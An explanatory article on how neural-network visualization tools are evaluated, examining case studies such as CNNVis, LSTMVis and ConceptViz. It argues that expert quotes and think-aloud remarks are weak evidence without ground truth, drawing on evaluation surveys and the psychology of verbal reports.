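# Expert judgement and think-aloud quotes as evidence for neural-network visualization tools

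## Neural-network visualization tools and the ways they are evaluated

A neural-network visualization tool is an interactive display of a network's data, internal activity, training or outputs, built to help people understand or improve the network. Such tools predate the current wave of machine learning. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, credits much of their popularity to a 2014 technique by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus that projected the features inside an image classifier back into pictures. Researchers have since published tools for most kinds of network, including the language models behind today's chatbots. To argue that a tool works, they often quote experts who tried it. These experts are participants chosen for their knowledge of machine learning or of the field where the model will be used. How well their quotes support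 a claim about the tool depends on what the network contains, what the display leaves out, and what the researchers measured.

### What a network contains and why it is hard to read

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ,

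a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where f might be the function that leaves positive sums alone and turns negative sums into zero. Given inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −1, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. Swap the two weights and the activation is 1.

The neurons in a neural network are arranged in layers (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023, *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*). The input layer holds the features of an example, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each hidden layer transforms the activations of the layer before it. The output layer gives the result, which for a classifier is usually a probability for each class.

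Training sets the network's weights. The training program feeds the network a batch of examples and measures the error between its outputs and the correct labels, using a formula called the loss function. It then calculates the gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. After training, engineers test the network on examples it was not trained on.

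Nobody decides what a particular neuron is for. Hohman and colleagues attribute the difficulty of reading a trained network to its size and its many nonlinear steps. In 2018 they wrote of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights); large language models now have many billions. Printing them all would describe the network completely but explain almost nothing, because the effect of one weight depends on thousands of others. The activations are no easier to read, because a layer of 1,000 neurons turns each photograph into a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space that nobody can look at directly.

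### The main kinds of display

Every display leaves out some information. A two-dimensional projection turns each example's long list of activations into a position on a scatter plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the directions in which the data vary most. Two other common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep close neighbours close. Viewers look for clusters and for classes that overlap. Hohman and colleagues warn that the plot depends heavily on the method, and that t-SNE is sensitive to settings the analyst must choose.

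A saliency map marks the parts of an input said to have mattered most to an output, usually as a heatmap over a photograph. La Rosa and colleagues describe two ways of computing one. Gradient methods give a pixel a high value if a small change in it would greatly change the score for, say, "dog". Perturbation methods erase or edit parts of the image and record how much the score changes.

Feature visualization software starts with a part of the network, often a single neuron, and adjusts a synthetic image step by step until that part's activation is very high. People then look at the image, which may contain something like fur or wheels, and guess what that part responds to.

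Training curves are the simplest of these displays and perhaps the most used. They plot loss and accuracy after each epoch, so an engineer can notice, for instance, when a network keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on others. Graphs of components show layers or neurons as nodes and the connections between them as lines. They suit small networks, but in large ones the lines cross so often that Hohman and colleagues call the result a "hairball". Tool builders respond by bundling the lines or collapsing groups of nodes.

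Most tools combine several of these views and let the user move between them. *InTraVisTo* (2025) shows the internal states of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, along with the flow of information between its layers, and allows the user to inject altered information and watch what follows. *MoEXViz* (2026) deals with models that send each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks. It offers a UMAP projection of those sub-networks, grids of their activations, and samples of the text that each one handled. (Engineers call the sub-networks "experts", which has nothing to do with the human experts who evaluate tools.)

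### Types of evaluation

Visualization researchers take most of their vocabulary for evaluation from *Empirical Studies in Information Visualization* (Lam, Bertini and colleagues, 2011), which sorts evaluations by goal into seven "scenarios". *A Systematic Review on the Practice of Evaluating Visualization* (Isenberg, Isenberg and colleagues, 2013) applied the scheme to 581 papers from the IEEE Visualization conference and added an eighth, the inspection of results. Five of the eight matter most for tools that display neural networks.

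| Type | What researchers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Case-study reasoning about data | Follow a real or imagined analyst through a problem | Whether the tool leads to valid insights |
| User experience | Ask participants for opinions, in interviews or on rating scales | How useful and usable people find the tool |
| User performance | Set tasks and record the results | Speed, accuracy or quality of the work |
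| Inspection of results | Examine the tool's pictures and argue from what is visible | Whether the pictures look right, or better than a rival's |
| Algorithm performance | Run the software on test data | Running time, or the quality of the computed output |

The other three cover how people work before they have the tool, how well a display communicates to an audience, and how groups analyse data together. Later reviewers have kept the scheme and extended it. In *A Review and Analysis of Evaluation Practices in VIS Domain Applications*, Xing, Cantareira and colleagues (2024) coded 140 papers and added two types, one for whether a tool works with more data or for other uses, and one for whether a tool designed with a few experts suits the rest of their field. User experience and case-study reasoning dominated their sample.

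Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, used the same types to read 52 papers on visualization for machine learning. One of their examples is a case-study passage in which an analyst using a tool called Summit concludes that an image classifier tells black bears from brown bears by colour. This conclusion is an insight, meaning a statement about the data or the model that a user reports after looking at a visualization, whether or not it is true. Subramonyam and Hullman observe that the implied measure in this type of evaluation is the validity of the insights, which is demanding because somebody has to establish it.

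The case-study label also covers two kinds of document. A case study in the strict sense describes a real person using the tool on a real or benchmark problem. In a usage scenario, the tool's authors describe how an imagined analyst would use it. Both read as stories of discovery, and Subramonyam and Hullman found that it was not always clear from papers whether the authors had taken part.

Inspecting results requires no participants. In one paper in the sample, the researchers point to their own figure and remark that the digits 1, 2 and 7 are often confused because their shapes are similar. Anyone can count the confusions in the data, but the explanation by shape is the researchers' interpretation. User performance studies are less open to interpretation because the researchers fix the task beforehand and record how long people take and how often they are right. But these studies need tasks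 with right answers, which rules out a task like "understand this network".

### Three claims that evidence can support

An evaluation may support the claim that people like a tool, that the tool improves their work, or that what they report about the network is true. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Whether users like a tool is the easiest thing to establish. A questionnaire is a good way to learn, for example, that eight engineers find a display useful. Isenberg and colleagues caricature the weakest version of this evidence as a report that researchers showed their system to collaborating experts "and they really liked it". They consider expert feedback valid and important, but criticize the lack of rigour in how researchers collect and report it.

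Subramonyam and Hullman describe a single scenario in which a tool seems helpful as an existence proof, meaning evidence that the tool can help at least once. To show that it improves people's results on average, researchers have to study more cases and compare them with a baseline, which is what the same people would achieve without the tool or with a simpler one. Without that comparison, researchers can't rule out that an engineer who found a bug with a new display might have found it in ten minutes with a spreadsheet.

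A user's statement about a network has to be checked directly, because the user's approval of a tool, or an improvement made with it, doesn't show that the statement is true. Suppose an engineer is studying a network that classifies photographs of animals. She opens a t-SNE plot of one hidden layer, showing 300 photographs of dogs, and sees four clumps. She clicks on some points in the largest clump and finds dogs on grass. The researchers running the session have asked her to think aloud, or say what is on her mind while she works, and she says that the network has separate groups for indoor and outdoor dogs. Afterwards she rates the tool six out of seven for usefulness and asks when she can install it.

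She does not know that the researchers have replaced the layer's activations with random numbers drawn from a single distribution with no groups in it. The clumps come from the projection. Subramonyam and Hullman note that t-SNE, without proper tuning, can lead people to perceive structure that does not exist. The engineer's enthusiasm is genuine, so the first claim holds. Her statement about the network has no support, since nothing she saw came from the network, and it is false as a description of the points on her screen.

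Whether the tool improved her work is still an open question. If she collected 500 more photographs of dogs outdoors, retrained the network and got better accuracy, the improvement would not show that her statement was true, because extra training data often helps whatever the reason for collecting it. A user may also find a display tiresome, do no better work with it, and still report something true.

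### Why ground truth is usually missing

Someone had to know the right answer to say that the engineer was wrong. In machine learning, "ground truth" often means just the labels attached to the data, which is how La Rosa and colleagues use it. Judging an insight requires a wider sense of the term, in which ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the tool and the person using it.

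A network's outputs can often be checked against ground truth. Hohman and colleagues describe a project in which a network estimated population from satellite images. Heatmaps of its errors highlighted three areas full of buildings where no one was registered as living: an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World. Anyone with the population records can confirm those errors. Hohman and colleagues also say that the maps help to show that the network is learning high-level features of the images, but population records cannot confirm this because it is a claim about the inside of the network. The errors are consistent with a network that responds to buildings and roads in general, but they also fit other explanations, such as a response to some texture that built-up areas share.

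A network's outputs alone cannot show how it computes them, because two networks can compute exactly the same function in different ways. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this fact. For example, one small network could compute the absolute value of a number x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with one neuron active for positive inputs and another for negative ones. A second could compute it as 2·max(0, x) − x, using a single neuron and a direct connection from the input. Both return 3 for 3 and −3, and they agree on every other number. The statement "this network has a neuron that responds to negative numbers" is true only of the first, but no test of inputs and outputs can tell the two networks apart.

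With networks this small, one can read the formula and see which statement is right. Some statements about a large network are also right, and all its weights are available, but training doesn't produce a description of them in terms a person would use, so no one has an answer key for checking those statements. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of research into the algorithms inside networks, researchers have so far dissected only toy models or small fragments of larger networks, and a central difficulty is distinguishing explanations that reflect the computation from narratives that people have imposed on it.

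Researchers also dispute whether a tool's output could be checked against one correct explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a neural network has no single "correct" explanation, since the right type of description depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for a bug and a scientist comparing networks may want different accounts of the same layer. Either account can still be false once it specifies a neuron, the inputs and the effect on the output. The paper asks researchers to state what they are explaining, under which assumptions and with how much uncertainty, much as clinical trials report confidence intervals along with effect sizes.

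Researchers often use a score in place of ground truth, and the score may be a poor substitute. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined metrics for judging short text labels for neurons, such as "responds to dogs". They made massive changes to the data that record which examples contain which concept. These changes should have altered any label's score, but on many commonly used metrics the scores barely changed. A good score on one of those metrics is therefore weak evidence that the label is true.

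Ground truth about the inside of a network is mostly available when someone has created it by building a small network to a known design, deliberately planting a fault in a model, or feeding random numbers into a display, as in the dog example.

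## How an expert's remark becomes a finding in a tool paper

Few tool papers have an answer key of this kind, so researchers rely heavily on what experts said and did. A remark becomes a published finding through a fairly standard series of steps, and the claim can grow at any of them. Experts first help the researchers decide what the tool should do. Later an expert, sometimes the same one, uses the tool in a session and comments on what it shows. The researchers then choose some of the comments, place them in a narrative of the session, and draw a conclusion about the tool in general.

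Two papers show each step from an expert's remark to a published finding. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a tool for convolutional networks, which engineers have long used to classify images. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for recurrent networks, which read a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and update a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each item.

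### How experts shape a tool before they try it

Liu and colleagues designed CNNVis with six deep-learning researchers over twelve months, with a discussion every two weeks. Three of the six are also co-authors. The researchers' remarks first appear in the paper as requirements for the tool. One researcher, called E3 in the paper, said that he often examined gradients when a network failed to train, and CNNVis displays gradients. E3 also supplied the basic network for the case studies, and the researchers helped choose the problems from their current work.

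This is a sensible way to build a useful tool. But it means that when E3 tried to find out why a network had stopped learning, he had a display he had asked for and a network he had built himself. His success is weak evidence of how someone without those advantages would do.

Strobelt and colleagues met members of a natural-language-processing group and a computational-biology group. From talks with deep-learning experts, they drew up three goals: to form a hypothesis about what the hidden state captures, to refine or reject it, and to compare models and datasets. They then put a working prototype online before publishing the paper, and revised it after strangers commented. Several online users asked to see annotations such as parts of speech alongside the text, and the next version included them.

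In the sample of papers that Subramonyam and Hullman read, about three quarters of the teams consulted experts on requirements. Half of the 52 papers involved machine-learning experts at this stage, and only five involved both machine-learning experts and domain experts. The groups ranged from two to twenty people, and many papers gave no reason for choosing those people.

### What the experts saw and what they changed

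After E3 altered the final step of his network and its loss function, the loss fell to about 2.0 and stayed there, with accuracy still poor. Liu and colleagues gave him a snapshot of the stalled network in CNNVis. He first coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing, but the changes were so small that he could hardly see the connections beyond the top two layers. When he coloured them by the weights themselves, the vast majority were negative. He then opened a table of activations and found groups of neurons with zero activation for every class of image. The share of such neurons rose from the lower layers to the higher.

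His explanation follows from how a neuron computes its activation. In this network each neuron turns a negative sum into zero, so the next layer never receives a negative input. If a neuron receives 2 and 3 and both its weights are −1, its sum is −5 and its activation is 0. Changing either weight slightly leaves the activation at 0, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the weights. E3 added batch normalization, which rescales a layer's sums using their average and spread across a batch of examples, to keep them from all falling below zero. The new network had an average error of 9.43% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

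This case study is good by the standards of these tools. An expert reported several things that anyone with the weights could check, worked out a cause, acted on it, and got a network that trained. But some checks are missing. CNNVis averages the weights between groups of neurons and hides the weaker connections by default, so E3's "overwhelming majority" refers only to the averaged connections shown on screen, and the paper gives no count over all the weights. Liu and colleagues write that after the fix the sums "should no longer be mostly negative", but they don't report checking whether this was so.

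An engineer might well have tried batch normalization without CNNVis, since it was already a known remedy. The paper's background section describes it as a way to speed up training and make a network less likely to get stuck. E3, however, said that he had spent a long time printing debugging information and had eventually given up, which is evidence that he would not have done so unaided. Still, nobody compared CNNVis with something simpler, such as a histogram of the weights in each layer.

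The paper's other written case study ends without a repair. Another of the six researchers, E2, compared versions of a network with different numbers of layers and neurons. He already knew that one version, which had four times as many neurons in each layer, was overfitting, meaning that it did much better on its training examples than on new ones. When he looked inside it, he saw several neurons that had learned to detect almost the same features, and he inferred that some were redundant. He then checked their activations and found them very similar, which the paper treats as verifying his inference.

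The table E2 used isn't enough to show that neurons are duplicates. It gives each neuron's average activation for each of the ten classes, and two neurons can share those ten averages while responding to different photographs. The error rates are consistent with his view, since the wide network got 12.33% of the test images wrong and the original got 11.33%. A more direct test would be to delete the apparent duplicates and measure the error again, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

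Strobelt and colleagues are more careful about this gap. In LSTMVis, the user selects a few words and sets a threshold, and the software finds which numbers in the hidden state stay above it throughout the selection. It then searches the dataset for other passages where a similar set of numbers is high and lists the 50 best matches. The researchers tried this on a network they had trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. Selecting part of a noun phrase returned almost entirely noun phrases, and selecting the start of a verb phrase returned mostly verb phrases. The researchers took this as a hint that the network had learned to tell the two apart, but added that "the tool itself cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis".

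So they checked outside the tool. They took every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled collection, recorded which numbers in the hidden state were high for each, and projected the patterns onto a plane with PCA, where the two kinds of phrase separated. This is better evidence than a couple of selected examples because it uses all the labelled phrases, but they still judged the separation by eye and gave no error rate. Since noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words, the separation may also reflect the words more than any representation of phrases.

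An artificial language of nested brackets was an easier case because the nesting depth at every position is known. Selecting a passage at the fourth level brought up other passages at the fourth level. Anyone can check such matches against the text, but this doesn't establish how the network keeps count.

In those examples, the tool's own authors did the analysis. The paper also describes a genomics researcher who got in touch after the tool's release. His network predicted where proteins bind to DNA, and he had trained it on a sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs. Using LSTMVis, he noticed that one layer was using very few of its available states and that another had artifacts from a poorly aligned layer. Strobelt and colleagues paraphrase these remarks and report that they fed into the design of later experiments, but give no accuracy for his network before or after. They do document changes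 to LSTMVis, which gained zooming, self-adjusting axes and extra annotation tracks as a result of the conversations.

### From the session to the general conclusion

Researchers choose which parts of a session to print. In the CNNVis paper, E3's comment that "it is awesome to have a toolkit like CNNVis" comes directly after the 9.43% error, where it reads as a verdict on the whole exercise. Liu and colleagues also print criticism, such as complaints about visual clutter, but mostly as the reason for a design change they then made. They do not report how many sessions there were with the finished tool, or whether anyone used it on a broken network and failed to find the problem.

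Strobelt and colleagues disclose a little more, mentioning that they trained and explored many models, datasets and tasks before picking a few to highlight. Subramonyam and Hullman single this out as an exception and argue that the effort behind a success story is useful information. A team could publish the same three case studies whether it needed three attempts to get them or thirty. Needing only three would make the tool remarkable, but if the team needed thirty, a new user should expect many failed attempts.

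The last step, from case studies to conclusion, goes furthest beyond the evidence. Liu and colleagues did case studies with members of the team that helped design CNNVis. They conclude that experts can use the tool to diagnose problems and refine a network, "which enables more rapid iteration and faster convergence in model construction". E3's case supports the claim about diagnosis and refinement, but only for one expert and one fault. The claim about speed requires a comparison, and nobody timed an iteration with or without the tool.

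Later retelling can exaggerate a result further. E3's repair left an error of 9.43%, but Subramonyam and Hullman, explaining how they coded papers, describe it as "lowering model error by 9%". The closest baseline is the original network's 11.33% error, which would make the drop 1.9 percentage points, but that network used a different loss function.

Strobelt and colleagues support their tool, LSTMVis, partly with usage figures. About 5,600 people visited its website in the first week, and the site had about 19,500 page views after 300 days. Around 400 programmers had starred the code on GitHub. Only about 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of those loaded the datasets from the introductory video and explored no further. They interpret these figures as a sign of reasonable interest for such a specialized tool, which seems right. Other research groups also applied LSTMVis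 to their own problems, including business-process data and vague language in privacy policies, which is better evidence that the tool is useful.

### Recent tools for language models

Tools for language models often display the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually have another language model write a short label for it. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool for finding the features that match a concept and checking whether their labels are right.

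The paper follows two people it calls domain experts. In one session, the user looked for features about plants and chose one labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". In one of the texts that strongly activated it, "plant" meant a factory, so the user inferred that the feature responds mainly to the word. The user then had the model continue a sentence about a beautiful garden while turning the feature up and down. The text was full of botanical vocabulary when the feature was turned up and shifted toward the surroundings and emotions when it was suppressed.

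This is an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal part of a network made to see whether the output changes as predicted. The CNNVis and LSTMVis interfaces offered no way to do this. The user's statement is considerably better supported than a remark about a picture, because the prediction could have failed. But the test used a single prompt, the results were judged by eye, and the account includes no comparison with an unrelated feature turned up by the same amount. The evidence from the second session is weaker. The user decided that one feature stood for heroes in general and another for characters from entertainment franchises, after the latter feature responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Monkey King, Sun Wukong.

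The study that follows is conventional. Twelve computer science students who had taken part in language-model research each had 20 minutes of training, 20 minutes to find the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions", and 20 minutes to explore freely. The researchers could have scored the set task by settling on a right answer or having judges rate the choices, but the published results consist of ratings and quotes. The students rated their agreement with ten favourable statements on a five-point scale, and the averages ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. The statement that a view "helps me verify the correspondence between features and concepts" averaged 4.42. The students evidently felt that they were verifying something, but how often they did so correctly is unknown. The paper nevertheless concludes that the tool "successfully bridges the gap between automated feature explanations and user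 understanding".

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use expert judgement differently, to train a classifier. Their tool finds features whose labels are wrong. They acknowledge that no ground truth exists for the labels, so they use consensus instead. Three language models each write a label for a feature, three metrics score the labels, and agreement counts as a sign of reliability. Kim, Lee and colleagues added the metrics because the language models might agree because of a shared bias. A person inspects a small number of features and sorts them into categories such as "well-explained" or "noisy activation", and the classifier learns from those decisions to sort the rest.

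The case study involved three domain experts and 16,384 features. Because the classifier learns from the expert's sorting, a consistent mistake in that sorting can spread to thousands of features, whereas an expert's mistaken remark in the CNNVis paper would have misled readers about one network.

The newer tools let users check more, but their evaluations still depend on what a few people say. This is also true outside language models. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining predictions from weather data, reports an evaluation with two visualization experts and one meteorological data expert. The paper defends the panel's size as "established practice" for specialized systems and names long-term case studies as the next step. *Complex Cognition* (2026), a paper on the theory behind such systems, offers a reason for relying on such evaluations. Comparing people's performance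 with two tools is fairly easy when the task is simple, but designing such an experiment for a complex analysis is very difficult, so few researchers try.

Even a comparison of tools may measure only opinion. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) had 31 graduate students use their tool for watching a small network train and six rival tools, in random order, for five to seven minutes each. Their tool averaged 80.97 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, just ahead of the runner-up's 77.82, and also had the highest average for trust. The researchers hypothesized about *perceived* interpretability and measured it, but they did not test whether the students understood training better afterwards.

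### How common the pattern is

Subramonyam and Hullman provide the most direct count of how tool papers support their claims. They started with 259 papers from an earlier survey of visualization conferences and journals for 2010 to 2020, and added 155 from a keyword search covering 2020 to 2022. They kept papers that contributed an interactive visualization, explained how a user could change something in the machine-learning process with it, stated design goals, and included some evaluation. This left 76 papers, of which they analysed 52. Both researchers read the same five to develop a list of codes, then split the sample and spent two to three hours on each paper. For each insight in a paper, they recorded what a person needed to know to reach it, any resulting action, and whether that action really happened.

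All 52 papers used case-study reasoning. About two thirds (65.4%) added evidence on user experience. Only eight measured user performance. The researchers' count of what happened after an insight is the most revealing part:

| What the paper reports | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| An action that somebody actually took | 27 |
| – including at least one by an expert | 15 |
| – by the tool's authors only | 12 |
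| Only a hypothetical action | 15 |
| No action | 10 |
| An effect of an action on the model or its training, described or measured | 19 |

By this standard, CNNVis is one of the better-supported tools, because an expert acted and the paper reported an error rate. LSTMVis is among the papers that proposed vaguer actions, such as informing later experiments. Of the 52 papers, 33 give no concrete evidence that using the tool affected a model.

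In most of the papers, the evidence for an insight is that an expert voiced it. Authors quote experts thinking aloud to signal that the analysis was meaningful, but few asked the experts to assess their own findings. Subramonyam and Hullman write that it was usually implicit that an expert who made an observation "must have faith in that observation". Authors then treat the remark as correct, often without checking it.

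A few teams did check their findings. One tested whether a user's insight held for other inputs and network designs. Others pointed to agreement with earlier research, as Strobelt and colleagues did when their bracket example matched older findings about networks that count. Such agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Subramonyam and Hullman worry that researchers may unintentionally build a tool that brings out what they already know about a familiar dataset. That tool would look excellent in its own paper but could be useless on data that nobody has studied.

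Tool papers typically describe one to three successes, which show that a tool can help but not how much it helps on average. Suppose ten engineers each spend an afternoon with a new tool and one finds a serious bug. A paper about that engineer would be accurate, but the average benefit could still be negative if the other nine would have found bugs with their usual debugger.

Subramonyam and Hullman consider it reasonable for researchers who are trying out a new kind of display to learn what is possible to work closely with a few experts and report what happened, without proving an average benefit. Visualization researchers call this a design study, and it has its own standards of rigour. Subramonyam and Hullman object to papers that describe a design study but state the conclusion as if it came from a controlled comparison. Because the fault is in the scope of the claim, many of their recommendations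 concern reporting.

Their percentages shouldn't be applied to the whole field. They say the sample is not comprehensive, and their methods section gives no rule for choosing 52 papers out of 76. One person coded most of the papers, although the two discussed the results every week. Neither identifies as a machine-learning researcher. The sample stops in 2022, leaves out machine-learning conferences, and includes tools for decision trees and other models that are not neural networks. Any selection bias probably made the field look better, because the filter removed papers that had no evaluation or did not explain how a user could change anything.

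### What papers leave out about their studies

In *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2021) coded only evaluations in which people took part, 71 in total, from 67 papers published between 2012 and 2020. They most often rejected a paper because its authors had written the use case without expert feedback or had ignored human factors in a case study. Their sample should therefore contain the more careful work.

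The median study had six participants. About 65% of the studies collected only qualitative results, such as interviews and observations, and 9% collected only numbers. About 35% included no information about how participants learned to use the system, and 38 of the 71 omitted the session length. In some papers, Sperrle and colleagues could not work out who the participants were, what they had been told to do, or what the study was meant to measure.

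These omissions make a quote hard to interpret. Praise from someone who has just had a half-hour tour from the tool's designer is different evidence from praise by someone who has used the tool at work for four months, but the two can look the same in print. Sperrle and colleagues also describe a fraud-detection paper in which experts reported more confidence in their diagnoses when they used the system, with no explanation of what they were comparing it with. Another fraud-detection tool was evaluated by counting certain patterns of interaction as insights. That count would record that people had used the tool in a certain way, whether or not they had learned anything true.

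Better designs were available at the time. In a series of studies on topic models, which sort documents by subject, one research group had experts refine a model and then asked independent coders to rate the refined and unrefined versions without knowing which was which. These studies had no ground truth either, but the blind ratings separated the quality of the result from the expert's satisfaction with having produced it.

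### How often researchers test explanations with people

The newest large count covers explanation methods of all kinds, with or without a visualization. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in a database of scholarly literature. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user interview" or "human evaluation" and got 253 papers, of which 16 were off topic. Three people scored each paper. Of the 237 on-topic papers, 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

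The figure in the title is almost certainly too low. A paper that ran a user study but described it in other words, or mentioned it only in the main text, was counted as not having one because nobody read the paper itself. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. Even 7% may be too low for prominent work. In an earlier review they cite, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five evaluated the method with users and one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone. The more solid result comes from the papers that Suh and colleagues did read. Among those whose abstracts used the language of human evaluation, 46% had not carried one out.

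Of the 128 papers that ran human studies, thirteen did not state how many people took part, and several had only two or three domain experts. Many evaluations consisted only of asking participants whether they found the method explainable, or having them choose between it and an obviously bad alternative. Suh and colleagues also give a paper full marks for any human experiment, so their score doesn't show whether the study measured what people liked or what they got right.

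User studies are much more common in research on systems that let people work with charts through a language model. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey of these systems, found user evaluations in 25 of 48 papers, with a median of 12 participants. Eight of the 25 included expert users. Nearly all of them followed a similar plan, in which researchers watched people use the system, interviewed them and gave them a questionnaire.

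## What thinking aloud can and cannot show

Most quotes in tool papers come from sessions in which someone talked while using the tool or answered questions soon afterwards. Usability testers adopted this procedure in the early 1980s from psychology, where researchers had long argued over whether people can report their own thoughts at all. The psychologists who defended such reports set fairly strict conditions for them, which usability testers have since loosened.

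### Which spoken reports count as data

Much of the case for trusting spoken reports comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). At the time, many psychologists dismissed everything people said about their own thinking as "introspection". Ericsson and Simon proposed treating these reports like any other measurement, such as reaction times or eye movements, which researchers can interpret once they have a theory of how people produce them.

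In their theory, people working on a task hold a few items in short-term memory and can say aloud what is there. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head might say "carry the three" and then "315". This is good evidence that she computed 7 × 45, because it is hard to see where else 315 would have come from. But she can't report how she knew that seven fives are 35, because she retrieved it and only the result entered her short-term memory.

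Ericsson and Simon divide speech into three levels by how much extra mental work it takes:

- Level 1 is saying something that is already in verbal form, like "315".
- Level 2 is putting into words something held in another form, such as an image. This may slow people down, but it should not change the course of their thinking.
- Level 3 requires people to select, infer or explain, so it brings in thoughts they might not otherwise have had.

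An engineer who looks at a scatter plot and says "four clumps" is speaking at Level 2. If a researcher asks her why the clumps are separate, her answer will be at Level 3. She may not have had a reason in mind until the question made her construct one.

Having to give reasons can change how people perform. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. In another, clinical psychologists judged a series of profiles while an experimenter asked for explanations. They took two or three times as long as when they worked silently, and the statistics suggested that they also weighed the evidence differently.

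*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends telling people to concentrate on the task and merely voice their thoughts, so that they don't start explaining them. It also recommends a few warm-up problems, such as 24 × 36, because people have a deeply ingrained habit of explaining themselves to a listener. Proper think-aloud speech is mostly fragments, so when a quote in a tool paper is a complete, well-argued sentence, the expert was probably explaining something to the researcher, or the researchers tidied it up.

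Even a good transcript is incomplete. People tend to fall silent when the work gets difficult, which is often when researchers would most like to hear from them. Practice also removes steps from short-term memory, so an expert may glance at a training curve and say "overfitting" without being able to report how she recognized it. Experts are still useful participants, since chess masters and other expert performers voice plans and evaluations when they think aloud. But a transcript is better evidence of the thoughts it contains than of the absence of others, so an expert who voiced no doubts may still have had some.

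### The dispute over reasons

Three years earlier, Nisbett and Wilson had reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, presented to shoppers as a consumer survey, 52 passersby looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly.

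Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain their own behaviour often don't consult any memory of what happened in their minds. Instead, they pick a cause that seems plausible, as an outsider would. Another of their experiments supports this more directly. Students read a harrowing passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted much the same effect.

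Nisbett and Wilson chose situations for these studies in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies don't show that people could never report their mental processes accurately.

Ericsson and Simon accept the findings but reply that people could not have answered most of the questions from memory. Some questions came too long after the event. Others asked people to generalize, to imagine different conditions, or to explain a difference between groups when each person had been in only one. The stockings experiment fits this reply well. Each shopper saw the row once and made one choice, but the effect of position appears only across many shoppers' choices, so no shopper had a memory of it to report.

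The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon's list of what people can report is similar. Both also give reasons to distrust people's accounts of what caused their behaviour.

A quote such as "the heatmap helped me find the bug" is hard for a tool paper to use as evidence because it is a causal claim. The engineer can report that she looked at the heatmap and then thought of the bug, but she did not observe what would have happened without it.

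### Whether talking changes the work

The largest test of Ericsson and Simon's theory is a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* They combined 94 comparisons between people who talked while doing a task and people who did it silently, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero), and this held after they adjusted for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Every kind of talking tended to slow people down.

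This is good evidence for the theory, even though one of its inventors was a co-author. But an average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had students do four kinds of problem, some silently and some while thinking aloud. Talking raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students had to choose the better of two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. The theory predicted no effect on the gambles, and it suggested a risk for a set of visual puzzles, where talking made no significant difference. Each figure comes from only six students, so the sizes are uncertain, but Russo and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should check for an effect by including a silent group.

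Later experiments also found exceptions. In *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) had 32 people break number codes while small tasks interrupted them, and those thinking aloud responded more slowly to the interruptions. Hertzum and Holmegaard also cite a study in which talking lowered people's success on spatial problems but not on verbal ones. This calls for some caution with visualization tools, although the meta-analysis found no such pattern overall.

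Researchers studying a tool shouldn't use think-aloud sessions to measure how fast people work, and if they want to measure accuracy, they should have some participants work in silence. Thinking aloud probably won't distort the work much in other ways, as long as nobody asks participants for explanations.

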